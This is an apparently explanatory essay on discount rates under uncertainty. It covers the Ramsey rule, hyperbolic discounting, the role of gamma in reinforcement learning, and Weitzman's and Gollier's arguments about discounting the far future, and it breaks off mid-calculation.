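# Declining discount rates under uncertainty and how AI agents should weigh the distant future

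## What discounting is and where discount rates come from

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments discount when they decide whether a flood barrier is worth its price, economists when they estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and engineers build discounting into many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by trial and error. The usual method applies a constant rate, so each year of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining value. Under a declining discount rate, that proportion shrinks as the delay grows, so the distant future keeps more of its weight. A declining rate can come from uncertainty about which constant rate is right or from a bias towards the present, and these two sources have different consequences for anyone who acts on the rate.

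The discount factor D(t) is the value today of one unit received t years from now. The discount rate is the proportional rate per year at which D(t) falls, r = −(1/D)(dD/dt). A constant rate gives D(t) = e^(−rt).

Because the rate sits in the exponent, small differences in it become enormous over long periods. A million dollars due in 200 years is worth about $135,000 today at 1%, $335 at 4% and 83 cents at 7%. A project that costs $1,000 now and delivers that million is therefore an excellent bargain at the lowest of these rates and a waste of money at the other two. (The figures assume continuous compounding. The yearly formula 1/(1+r)^t, common in government guidance, gives $392 instead of $335 at 4%.)

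### Four reasons to discount

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes "time discounting", which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from "time preference", the preference for having wellbeing sooner. The distinction matters because people who agree on a discount rate may have different reasons for it, some much easier to defend than others.

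Pure time preference means counting wellbeing for less only because it comes later. Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) called this "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Many economists and philosophers still agree, because curing a headache does the same good in any year. Hilary Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* sets out a further argument. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, while everyone else would fare the same either way. Living later would benefit Sarah and harm nobody, yet a planner with a positive rate of pure time preference may rank it as the worse outcome.

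The main argument for a positive rate is that a zero rate would demand too much sacrifice. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, on plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would oblige people to save over two thirds of their income for their successors. Ramsey had met the same difficulty in his own illustration, where a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300. Some economists reply that the fault lies elsewhere in the model, because extra consumption loses its value faster than Arrow assumed. A second, more technical argument is that wellbeing summed over an endless future may have no finite total, which makes some futures impossible to compare. Any positive rate, however tiny, solves this problem, so the argument doesn't support a rate of one or two per cent a year in particular.

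Economic growth is a less controversial reason to discount. An extra $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and if incomes keep rising, people in 2150 will be much richer than people today. This is a reason to discount money and goods, but not wellbeing itself. If later generations turn out poorer, the same reasoning implies that their gains in money and goods should count for more.

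A benefit may also never arrive. If some event has a 1% chance per year of wiping it out, the chance that it survives for t years is e^(−0.01t), or about 37% after a century. Multiplying the benefit by that chance is the same as discounting it at 1%, even for someone with no impatience. The chance of loss per unit of time is called the hazard rate. Frederick and colleagues trace the idea back at least to the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates saved little: "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." But hazard explains only part of people's impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that the discount rates predicted from mortality alone are 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in humans and animals.

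The last reason to discount is that money can earn a return elsewhere. Ramsey remarked that someone who can lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1+r) in a year, since either can be exchanged for the other. By the same logic, a government should not put money into a project that returns 3% if it could earn 5% elsewhere. In an economy that already saved the right amount, this market rate would equal the rate built from time preference and growth. In practice the two can differ, and Greaves resolves the apparent conflict by asking how the money would otherwise be used. If welfare considerations call for a rate of 2%, the 3% project is better than consuming the money today but worse than investing it at 5%, so it is worth funding only if the money would otherwise be consumed.

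### The Ramsey rule

Pure time preference and growth combine in a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much; with η = 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Greaves describes a thought experiment for finding one's own η, in which an official moves money from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000 and some of it is lost in the transfer. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 60%, but no more, has an η of 1.

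To derive the formula, suppose society gives up k units of consumption now to gain one unit in t years. If an extra unit adds c^(−η) of wellbeing at consumption level c, the sacrifice reduces wellbeing by k·c₀^(−η), where c₀ is consumption today. The later gain is worth e^(−δt)·(c₀e^(gt))^(−η), because consumption grows at rate g and later wellbeing is discounted at rate δ. The loss and the gain are equal when k = e^(−(δ+ηg)t). This k is the discount factor, so the discount rate is δ + ηg.

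The British government used a version of the rule for over twenty years. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* puts δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then adds 1% for catastrophic risk, so that

0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

More than half of the total comes from the assumption that people will be richer. For health benefits, the government left out the growth term and used 1.5%. It has since cut the headline rate to 3% after an independent review (University of York, 2026). The reviewers warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, because it reduces a complicated question about social welfare to a few numbers that are hard to measure (Freeman and Groom, 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*).

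The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much to spend on slowing climate change, and Greaves attributes the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates. Stern used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, and Nordhaus used 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between them, although people often present the dispute as one about the ethics of impatience. The rest comes from differences in their assumptions about growth and about how much it matters that later people are richer.

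In an encyclopedia overview of discounting, Traeger points out that the Ramsey rate is constant only if δ, η and g all are. If growth slows over the coming century, the rate falls too, even without any uncertainty about the future.

### Three discount curves

Exponential discounting weights something at a delay t from now by e^(−rt), and its rate r is the same at every delay. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1+kt), and its rate is k/(1+kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero. Quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting gives full weight to the present and a weight of βδ^t to anything t periods away, with β below 1. (The δ here is a discount factor per period, close to 1, unlike the δ in the Ramsey rule, which is a rate.) β lowers the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion, and from the first period onwards the weights fall at a constant rate.

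The table gives the value today of one unit received after various delays. The exponential curve uses r = 4%, the hyperbolic curve k = 0.04, and the quasi-hyperbolic curve β = 0.7 and δ = 0.96, with one-year periods.

| Delay in years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.465 |
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
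| 100 | 0.018 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.111 | 0.0002 |

The exponential and hyperbolic curves both start with a discount rate of 4% and are almost identical after a year. After 200 years, the hyperbolic discounter values the benefit more than 300 times as highly as the exponential discounter does. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter reduces the value by a third in the first year and by about 4% in each later year.

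Psychologists and economists adopted the two non-exponential curves because they describe people's choices better. Frederick and colleagues cite an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The evidence for a smooth hyperbola is weaker than these figures suggest. Frederick and colleagues also compared estimates across many studies and found no further decline in the rate after excluding studies with horizons of a year or less. That pattern looks more like one steep early drop than a smooth curve. They also discuss a study by Daniel Read, who found roughly equal rates for three successive eight-month intervals but a lower rate when he asked about the whole two years at once. Some of the apparent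 decline may therefore come from how people judge long intervals.

### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an AI system, the agent, to maximise a sum of rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Over many trials the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the total goes up. In the standard set-up that total is a discounted one:

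G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting with steps in place of years, at a rate of −ln γ per step. An agent with γ near zero is short-sighted, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and one with γ near 1 gives later rewards much more weight.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Later steps still count, since at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight. By the definition of effective horizon in Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it takes about 300 steps to cover 95%. The length of a step matters as much as γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 that acts once a day has a horizon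 of a little over three months, while one that acts ten times a second has a horizon of ten seconds. To match the Treasury's old rate of 3.5% a year, the daily agent would need a γ of about 0.9999.

Changing γ can change what an agent does even if its environment stays the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork in the road where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.5 when γ is 0.99. The agent goes right at intermediate values of γ. It goes left when γ is very low, because it ignores the gain, or very high, because it gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows.

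γ affects exploration too. Tannira and Bettencourt work through a choice between a safe option and a risky one that pays 1 every time if it is good and nothing if it is bad, where a single try reveals which. If the risky option has a 10% chance of being good, an agent with γ = 0 will try it only when the safe option pays less than 0.10. With γ = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.53, because the agent has more future in which to use what it learns.

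Researchers very often choose γ for reasons unrelated to how much the future ought to matter. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the total discounted reward is finite even if the task never ends, and standard algorithms that repeatedly revise their estimates of future reward are sure to converge. William Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), add that the size of γ helps keep learning stable, and that researchers now treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting they tune to get good results. Tannira and Bettencourt likewise describe it as mostly a computational convenience.

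γ also has a principled interpretation as a probability of survival. If an episode has a probability γ of continuing after each step, γ^k is the chance that it is still running k steps later, and the discount reflects a hazard of the kind that Rae saw in sailors. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends this to any pattern of stopping times by weighting each step by the chance that the episode gets that far. However, few designers can say what the hazard is. Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an idealised agent that could learn any task, accepts the survival argument for a constant γ but objects that 1/(1−γ) is still an arbitrary time scale.

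Economists who set a rate for public projects and engineers who choose γ therefore both have to pick a number that matters a great deal and whose right value nobody knows. This raises the question of how to discount when the rate is unknown, given that averaging over the possibilities yields a declining rate. It also raises the question of how a declining rate affects an agent that acts on it, since the agent may later prefer to abandon its own plans.

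## Why uncertainty about the rate makes the effective rate fall

The earlier project costs $1,000 now and pays $1 million in 200 years. If the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the payoff is worth either about $135,000 or less than a dollar today. The average of these values is about $67,700, far more than the project costs. Discounting at the average rate of 4%, which is not one of the possible rates, would value the payoff at only $335.

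Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made the general argument that someone who doesn't know the rate should average the discount factors rather than the possible rates. The effective rate implied by that average falls as the delay grows.

### Averaging discount factors

Call the possible rates r₁, r₂ and so on, and their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. In scenario i, one unit received after t years is worth e^(−rᵢt) today. A person who has to decide now, before learning which scenario is real, can use the average of these values:

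A(t) = Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢt)

The present value of a benefit is its size multiplied by a discount factor, so the expected present value depends on the average factor. Discounting at the average rate gives a lower value because a fall in the rate adds more value than an equal rise removes. For $1 million received in 200 years, moving from 4% to 1% adds about $135,000 to the present value, while moving from 4% to 7% removes only about $335. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. When a curve bends upwards, as e^(−rt) does when r varies, the average of its values exceeds its value at the average r.

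Two different rates summarise A(t). The certainty-equivalent rate is the single constant rate that would give the same discount factor at date t:

R(t) = −(1/t) ln A(t)

The marginal rate, F(t) = −A′(t)/A(t), is the rate at which the average factor is falling in year t. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues) calls it the forward rate. We use R(t) to compare a benefit in year t with one today, and F(t) to compare it with one a moment later. Since R(t) is the average of the marginal rates between now and year t, it falls more slowly than F(t).

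Weitzman's averaging assumes that the project is small compared with the whole economy and that its payoff is unrelated to which scenario comes true. A project that pays most when the rate turns out to be high would gain less from the averaging, because its largest payoffs would be discounted most heavily. Weitzman thought the basic point would hold without these assumptions, though the mathematics would be harder. The result also depends on averaging present values. The economist Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead gives a rate that rises with the delay.

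### Why the rate falls towards the lowest possibility

Differentiating A(t) turns the marginal rate into a weighted average of the possible rates:

F(t) = Σ wᵢ(t)rᵢ, where wᵢ(t) = pᵢe^(−rᵢt)/A(t)

The weight wᵢ(t) is scenario i's share of the total expected present value. At t = 0 the weights equal the probabilities, so both F and R start at the mean rate. As t grows, the scenarios with high rates lose share because compounding reduces their present values to very little. If scenario 1 has the lowest rate, the weight of any other scenario relative to it is (pᵢ/p₁)e^(−(rᵢ−r₁)t), which shrinks to zero. Scenario 1's weight therefore approaches 1, and both the marginal rate and the certainty-equivalent rate approach r₁.

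A second differentiation shows that the marginal rate never rises on the way:

dF/dt = −Σ wᵢ(t)(rᵢ − F(t))²

The sum is the variance of the possible rates under the weights at date t, so the marginal rate keeps falling as long as more than one rate still has weight. It initially falls at a speed equal to the ordinary variance, so doubling the spread of the possible rates makes the initial decline four times as fast.

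Weitzman also proved a version in which the rate in each scenario changes over time and approaches a non-negative limit. The marginal rate then approaches the lowest of these limits.

The probability of the lowest rate affects how soon the effective rate approaches it, but not the limit. If a rate of 1% has only a 1% chance and a rate of 7% has a 99% chance, the 1% scenario still accounts for more than half of the expected present value of a benefit at least 77 years away. The value of the distant future thus depends heavily on which low rates someone considers possible, and there is little evidence about such unlikely rates.

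### The example of 1% and 7%

*Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) illustrates the result with a discount rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, as do Cropper and colleagues. The table follows that example over two centuries.

| Delay in years | Weight of the 7% scenario | Average discount factor | Factor at a constant 4% | Certainty-equivalent rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
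| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.701 | 0.670 | 3.56% | 3.13% |
| 50 | 4.7% | 0.318 | 0.135 | 2.29% | 1.28% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.184 | 0.018 | 1.69% | 1.01% |
| 200 | 0.0006% | 0.068 | 0.0003 | 1.35% | 1.00% |

After a century the 7% scenario has almost no weight, and the marginal rate is already close to 1%. *Discounting the Benefits of Climate Change Policies Using Uncertain Rates*, in the magazine Resources, points out that replacing 7% with 10%, or even 110%, would leave the far-future value virtually unchanged.

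The certainty-equivalent rate takes much longer to fall. At long delays, the average factor is almost exactly half of e^(−0.01t), because the 1% scenario has a 50% chance. That factor of one half adds (ln 2)/t to the rate, which is 0.69 percentage points after 100 years and still 0.17 points after 400. *Weitzman discounting*, from Pannell Discussions, warns against a related misreading. Even if the marginal rate were zero by year 100, a benefit in that year would still be discounted for all the earlier years.

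Weitzman used a thought experiment to distinguish the two rates. Suppose everyone knows that the rate will be 4% for the next century, but it is uncertain after that. The first century of discounting then removes 98% of the value of every later benefit. After that century, the marginal rate starts to fall from 4% towards 1%. The million dollars due in 200 years would be worth about $3,400 today, which is ten times its value at a constant 4% but only a twentieth of its value if the uncertainty began immediately.

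The falling marginal rate also removes an oddity that troubled Weitzman. At a constant rate of 4%, a catastrophe 400 years away counts for less than 2% as much as an equal one 300 years away, yet hardly anyone feels that the two differ so much. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the later catastrophe counts for about 37% as much as the earlier one.

The size of the effect depends on how wide the uncertainty is. According to Pannell Discussions, the effect for realistic spreads is small within about 50 years and matters mainly beyond 50 to 100. The effect is larger in the 1% and 7% example, where uncertainty more than doubles the value of a benefit 50 years away compared with discounting at the mean rate of 4%. Equal chances of 3% and 5%, which have the same mean, raise the value by only 13% at 50 years but almost quadruple it at 200.

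### Gamma-distributed rates and the hyperbola

Few people think only two rates are possible. A gamma distribution spreads the probability over all positive rates, with a single hump and a long tail towards high ones, and it makes the average easy to calculate. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1)e^(−br), where a and b are positive constants. Multiplying this density by the discount factor e^(−rt) gives r^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)r), which has the form of a gamma density with b + t in place of b, so the distribution shifts towards lower rates as t increases.

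A gamma distribution has mean a/b, so the marginal rate is a/(b+t). Written in terms of the original mean μ = a/b and variance σ² = a/b², the results are

A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²) and F(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

Weitzman later fitted this formula to a survey of economists and named the method gamma discounting. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, as in the 1% and 7% example, the marginal rate is 3.3% after 10 years, 1.9% after 50, 1.2% after 100 and 0.7% after 200. It eventually drops below 1% because a gamma distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

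If the standard deviation equals the mean, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution, in which lower rates are always likelier than higher ones. The average discount factor is then

A(t) = 1/(1 + μt)

This is the hyperbola 1/(1+kt), with k equal to the mean rate. A person who discounts exponentially but has this kind of uncertainty about the rate, with a mean of 4%, gives every delay the same weight as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.04. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, credit Sozou with the same result for an uncertain hazard rate. Tannira and Bettencourt also find that gamma-distributed hazards make the discount rate decline, and they connect the biological and economic versions of the argument. You therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether someone is biased towards the present or merely unsure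 of the rate.

Uncertainty of this kind can also make an endless stream of benefits infinitely valuable, even if every possible rate is positive. At a known rate r, a permanent income of $1 a year is worth 1/r, or $25 at 4%. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the income is worth either $100 or about $14, an average of $57. A gamma distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3% also gives $57. But under an exponential distribution, the average of 1/r is infinite because rates near zero are too likely. Weitzman found a similar problem in a later chapter, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*. In its model, the expected harm from warming approaches infinity if the rate of pure time preference has even a tiny probability of being near zero.

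### Why the uncertainty has to persist

In all these examples the rate is unknown but never changes. Suppose instead that a new coin toss sets it at 1% or 7% every year. The average discount factor is then

A(t) = (½e^(−0.01) + ½e^(−0.07))^t

which implies a constant rate of 3.96% at every delay. High years and low years offset each other on almost every path, and the chance of a hundred low years in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A benefit a century away is worth 0.019 per unit under the yearly tosses and 0.184 under a single toss that fixes the rate for good. Cropper and colleagues state the general rule: independent draws from the same distribution give a constant certainty-equivalent rate, and a declining one requires lasting uncertainty. Gollier, in *Should we discount the far distant future at its lowest possible rate?*, reaches the same conclusion in a model economy with an uncertain return on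 capital. There Weitzman's claim is qualitatively right if shocks to the return persist, but the discount rate should be the same at all delays if they don't.

Weitzman expected persistence because the return on capital a century from now depends on technologies that nobody can picture today, just as people a century ago could not picture computers. Some new technology might bring very rapid growth, or people might face crowding, pollution and disappointingly slow progress. These futures imply very different rates, and nothing obvious would make them converge. Even if rates do return to some long-run average, nobody knows its exact value, and that uncertainty does not average out over time.

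Cropper and colleagues apply the Ramsey rule to a case where long-run average growth in consumption is unknown, either 1% or 3% a year with equal chances. With no pure time preference and η = 2, and after an adjustment for yearly fluctuations in growth, the certainty-equivalent rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years. The fluctuations lower the rate by the same amount at every delay, so the decline comes entirely from not knowing the average.

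### What two centuries of interest rates show

Newell and Pizer tried to measure the persistence from history. In their simplest model, the interest rate equals an uncertain long-run mean plus a deviation, and each year a fraction ρ of the previous deviation carries over and a new random shock arrives. The marginal rate is

F(t) = m − s²t − v²Ω(ρ, t)

where m is the best estimate of the mean, s is the standard deviation of that estimate and v is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The function Ω measures how far the shocks accumulate. It is 0.5 when nothing carries over and levels off at about 312 when ρ is 0.96. When ρ is 1, so that deviations never fade, it grows roughly as t²/2 and passes 5,000 after a century.

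With values of m, s and v close to those in the American data, a ρ of 0.96 gives a marginal rate of 3.6% after 100 years, while a ρ of 1 gives about 1%. The result therefore depends on a small difference in ρ, which is hard to measure. Newell and Pizer used yields on long-term US government bonds from 1798 to 1999, adjusted for expected inflation after 1950. They estimated a persistence of 0.976, close enough to 1 that they could not reject a random walk, in which the best forecast of any future rate is the current one. They also could not rule out slow mean reversion, in which rates drift back to a long-run average.

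They therefore ran both models in a form that kept rates positive. Each simulation started with a rate of 4% and produced 100,000 possible paths over 400 years. The table shows the resulting present value of $100 received at various future dates.

| Delay in years | Constant 4% | Mean-reverting rates | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.98 | $2.61 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.04 | $0.10 | $1.54 |
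| 300 | under 1 cent | $0.01 | $0.89 |
| 400 | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | $0.66 |

Under the random walk, the marginal rate falls to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. Under mean reversion, it stays above 3% for two centuries and takes 400 years to reach 1%. A benefit 400 years away is worth 43,102 times as much under the random walk as under constant discounting, and 131 times as much under mean reversion.

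For climate policy the difference is smaller, because much of the damage from a ton of carbon comes in the nearer years, when the curves are close together. Newell and Pizer put the benefit of avoiding one ton of carbon emissions at $5.74 with a constant rate of 4%. The random walk model raises it by 82%, to $10.44, and the mean-reverting model raises it by 14%, to $6.52.

Newell and Pizer preferred the random walk. They argued that after 30 or 40 years of unusually low rates, people should expect low rates to continue. They also checked what each model would have forecast in the past. A forecast made in 1899 with the mean-reverting model would have given a 95% range entirely above the actual rates from the late 1930s onwards. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single history in which rates drifted downwards from 1800 until at least 1940, and such a record will favour a model in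 which rates don't tend to return to a mean.

Someone who can't choose between the models can average their discount factors, as Weitzman averaged scenarios. With equal weights, the average at 400 years is about 21,000 times the constant-rate figure, and with a 25% weight on the random walk it is still about 11,000 times that figure. The more persistent model dominates the average for the same reason the lowest rate does.

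### Random walks, negative rates and risk

*Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) studies the random walk at still longer delays. In its model, the interest rate is multiplied or divided by the same number each period, with equal probability. The paper proves that the average discount factor eventually behaves like K/√t, where K is a constant and t is the delay. On this curve, a benefit 400 years away is worth half as much as one 100 years away. At a constant rate of 4%, it would be worth about 1/160,000 as much. The Santa Fe Institute reports that after 500 years the value in the model could be a million times the value under exponential discounting.

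The square root comes from the paths on which rates stay low. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays below its starting point for t steps shrinks only as 1/√t. On most of those paths, the interest rate soon becomes so small that further delay hardly reduces present value. The marginal rate tends to zero, and a permanent income has infinite value, as it does under hyperbolic discounting.

This square-root curve appears only when the logarithm of the interest rate has no drift. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2014) examines a continuous-time version with drift added. If the logarithm tends to drift upwards, however slightly, the discount factor eventually falls exponentially, while if it tends to drift downwards, the factor stops falling and settles at a constant.

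The same paper tests a mean-reverting model that allows negative interest rates, since inflation has often exceeded the return on government bonds. Across 14 countries, real rates were negative about a quarter of the time. In this model the long-run rate is

r∞ = m − k²/2α²

where m is the average interest rate, k is the size of its random fluctuations and α is the speed at which it returns to the average. A small α means that deviations last a long time, and it lowers the long-run rate sharply. For the United States, the formula gives 2.1% against an average of 2.6%, and for the United Kingdom 2.8% against 3.3%. Spain shows how far persistence can push the result. Its average rate was 5.7%, but deviations lasted about 17 years, and the formula gives a long-run rate of −6.4%. Farmer and colleagues don't recommend using a negative rate like this. In the stable countries the rate usually settles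 within a few decades, much sooner than in the random-walk models, and ends only about a quarter below its average.

These estimates are rough. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2018) split each country's record into four equal parts and found that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Denmark had a positive long-run rate in all four.

Risk works in the other direction. Investors usually want a higher return for holding a bond whose price may swing over a long life, and this premium raises long-term rates. Weitzman's basic calculation leaves it out, as do Newell and Pizer. When Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting the distant future*, added it, the long-run rate became

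r∞ = m + qk/α − k²/2α²

where q is the extra return that investors require per unit of risk. If q is larger than k/2α, the long-run rate ends up above the average rate. Using both three-month and ten-year bonds, they estimated long-run rates of 1.7% for the UK and 2.2% for the US. Whether uncertainty lowers the rate that markets would set for the distant future is thus partly an empirical question about the price of risk.

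### Uncertainty about a hyperbolic rate

Weitzman's limit depends on exponential discounting within each scenario. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, consider a person who discounts hyperbolically but is unsure of the right k. The average discount factor is

A(t) = Σ pᵢ/(1 + kᵢt)

In every scenario the ordinary discount rate falls to zero, so Weitzman's theorem still holds but gives no way to tell the scenarios apart. A more useful summary is the single value of k that would give the same discount factor at date t. Anchugina and colleagues prove that this effective k falls steadily from the mean of the possible values. Its limit is their probability-weighted harmonic mean:

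K = 1/(Σ pᵢ/kᵢ)

When t is large, 1/(1 + kᵢt) is approximately 1/(kᵢt), so the average factor is approximately (1/t)Σ pᵢ/kᵢ. This equals 1/(Kt), where K is the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the kᵢ. If k is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 3%, the limit is about 1.64%, below the mean of 2% but well above the minimum. If the same three values were exponential rates, the limit would be 1%.

With equal chances of k = 1% and k = 7%, the effective k falls from 4% to 2.2% after a century and eventually approaches 1.75%. The 7% scenario always keeps at least an eighth of the weight, because the ratio between two hyperbolic discount curves approaches a constant, here one to seven. With exponential curves, the faster-falling one eventually becomes negligible beside the slower one.

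## The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle and how it was resolved

A planner who follows Weitzman's method converts a future benefit into today's money at each possible discount rate and averages the results. The planner could just as well convert today's cost into its value in the year the benefit arrives, again at each possible rate, and average those values. The two methods always agree about whether a project is worthwhile if the rate is certain, but they can disagree if it is uncertain, because averaging future values produces an effective rate that rises with the delay. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

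### One project, two verdicts

Suppose a project costs 1 now and will certainly pay 100 in 100 years. The market interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for the whole century.

| | Rate of 1% | Rate of 7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of the benefit | 36.8 | 0.09 | 18.4 |
| Net present value | 35.8 | −0.9 | 17.4 |
| Future value of the cost | 2.7 | 1,097 | 550 |
| Net future value | 97.3 | −997 | −450 |

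The project costs 1 and pays 100. The expected present value of that payoff is 18.4, so the planner should accept the project by that criterion. But the same money would grow to 550 on average in the market, so the planner should reject the project if the criterion is expected future value.

The methods agree that the project succeeds at 1% and fails at 7%, but they differ in how much weight they give the failure. In today's money, the planner can lose at most the 1 spent. In the money of year 100, the planner at 7% gives up 1,097 to receive 100, and this loss far outweighs the possible gain at 1%.

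The argument for future values comes from Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. The effective rate it implies is

R_G(t) = (1/t) ln Σ pᵢe^(rᵢt)

This is Weitzman's certainty-equivalent rate with both minus signs removed. In the example, both rates start at the mean of 4%. After a century, Weitzman's has fallen to 1.7%, while Gollier's has risen to 6.3%. Gollier's is approaching the highest possible rate, 7%, because that rate contributes nearly everything to an average of investment returns.

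Gollier's example was a project with a sure return of 1% a year, in an economy where capital will earn either 0% or 5%. After 200 years, a dollar becomes about $7 in the project and either $1 or about $17,000 in the market, so a planner who cares only about the average payoff should choose the market.

In a postscript, however, Gollier wrote of Weitzman and himself, "I believe that we are both wrong", since neither rule is based on anyone's actual preferences. Each rule implicitly assigns the risk to one generation. Under expected future value, the present generation invests a fixed sum and its descendants bear the risk, because they receive whatever it grows to. Expected present value puts the risk on the present generation, which must invest whatever turns out to be necessary to guarantee its descendants a fixed payoff.

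Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, describes these as answers to two different questions. Guaranteeing 100 in year 100 costs either 36.8 or 0.09 today, depending on the rate, so it costs 18.4 on average. Obtaining 100 only on average costs 0.18, because the high return in the 7% scenario makes up for the low return in the other. The guarantee costs about a hundred times as much because it has to deliver 100 in both scenarios.

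The planner can also choose a valuation date other than today or year 100. *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Freeman, 2009) explains that, as Cameron Hepburn and Ben Groom had shown, the effective rate depends on the valuation date. Neither rule determines which date is right, but a planner who values everything at a date before about year 61 will accept the project above, while one who chooses a later date will reject it.

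### How Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the methods

An extra unit of consumption in year 100 does much less good if capital has earned 7% for a century than if it has earned 1%, because people will be far richer. Neither average allows for this. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, published in 2010, bring it in through a simple model in which the order of events matters:

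1. The planner decides whether to commit to a small project with a known cost now and a known benefit in year t. At this point the planner knows only the probability pᵢ of each possible rate rᵢ.
2. An instant later everyone learns the true rate, which then holds for good.
3. People choose how much to consume and how much to save in each year, given that rate.

Let mᵢ(0) be the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption today would add in scenario i, and mᵢ(t) the wellbeing that one more unit in year t would add, with any pure time preference already included. Economists call these quantities marginal utilities. Someone who saves one unit today can consume e^(rᵢt) more units in year t. If people have chosen their savings well, a small change of this kind can't make them better off, so in every scenario

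mᵢ(0) = mᵢ(t)e^(rᵢt)

This optimality condition removes the disagreement. A project with cost C and benefit B raises expected wellbeing if

B Σ pᵢmᵢ(t) ≥ C Σ pᵢmᵢ(0)

The planner can use the optimality condition to rewrite this test in two ways. Replacing mᵢ(t) by mᵢ(0)e^(−rᵢt) gives a present-value test:

B Σ qᵢe^(−rᵢt) ≥ C, where qᵢ = pᵢmᵢ(0)/Σ pⱼmⱼ(0)

Replacing mᵢ(0) by mᵢ(t)e^(rᵢt) gives a future-value test:

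B ≥ C Σ qᵢ(t)e^(rᵢt), where qᵢ(t) = pᵢmᵢ(t)/Σ pⱼmⱼ(t)

These are Weitzman's and Gollier's rules with risk-adjusted probabilities in place of the ordinary ones. The adjustment gives a scenario more weight if an extra unit of consumption is worth more there. Both rules come from the same inequality, so they always lead to the same decision and the same effective rate.

The 100-year project shows how large the adjustment can be. Assume for now that marginal utility today is the same in both scenarios. By the optimality condition, marginal utility in year 100 is then proportional to e^(−1) in the 1% scenario and to e^(−7) in the 7% scenario. The risk-adjusted probability of the 7% scenario, seen from year 100, is therefore 0.25% instead of 50%. The future value of the cost becomes

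0.9975 × 2.7 + 0.0025 × 1,097 ≈ 5.4

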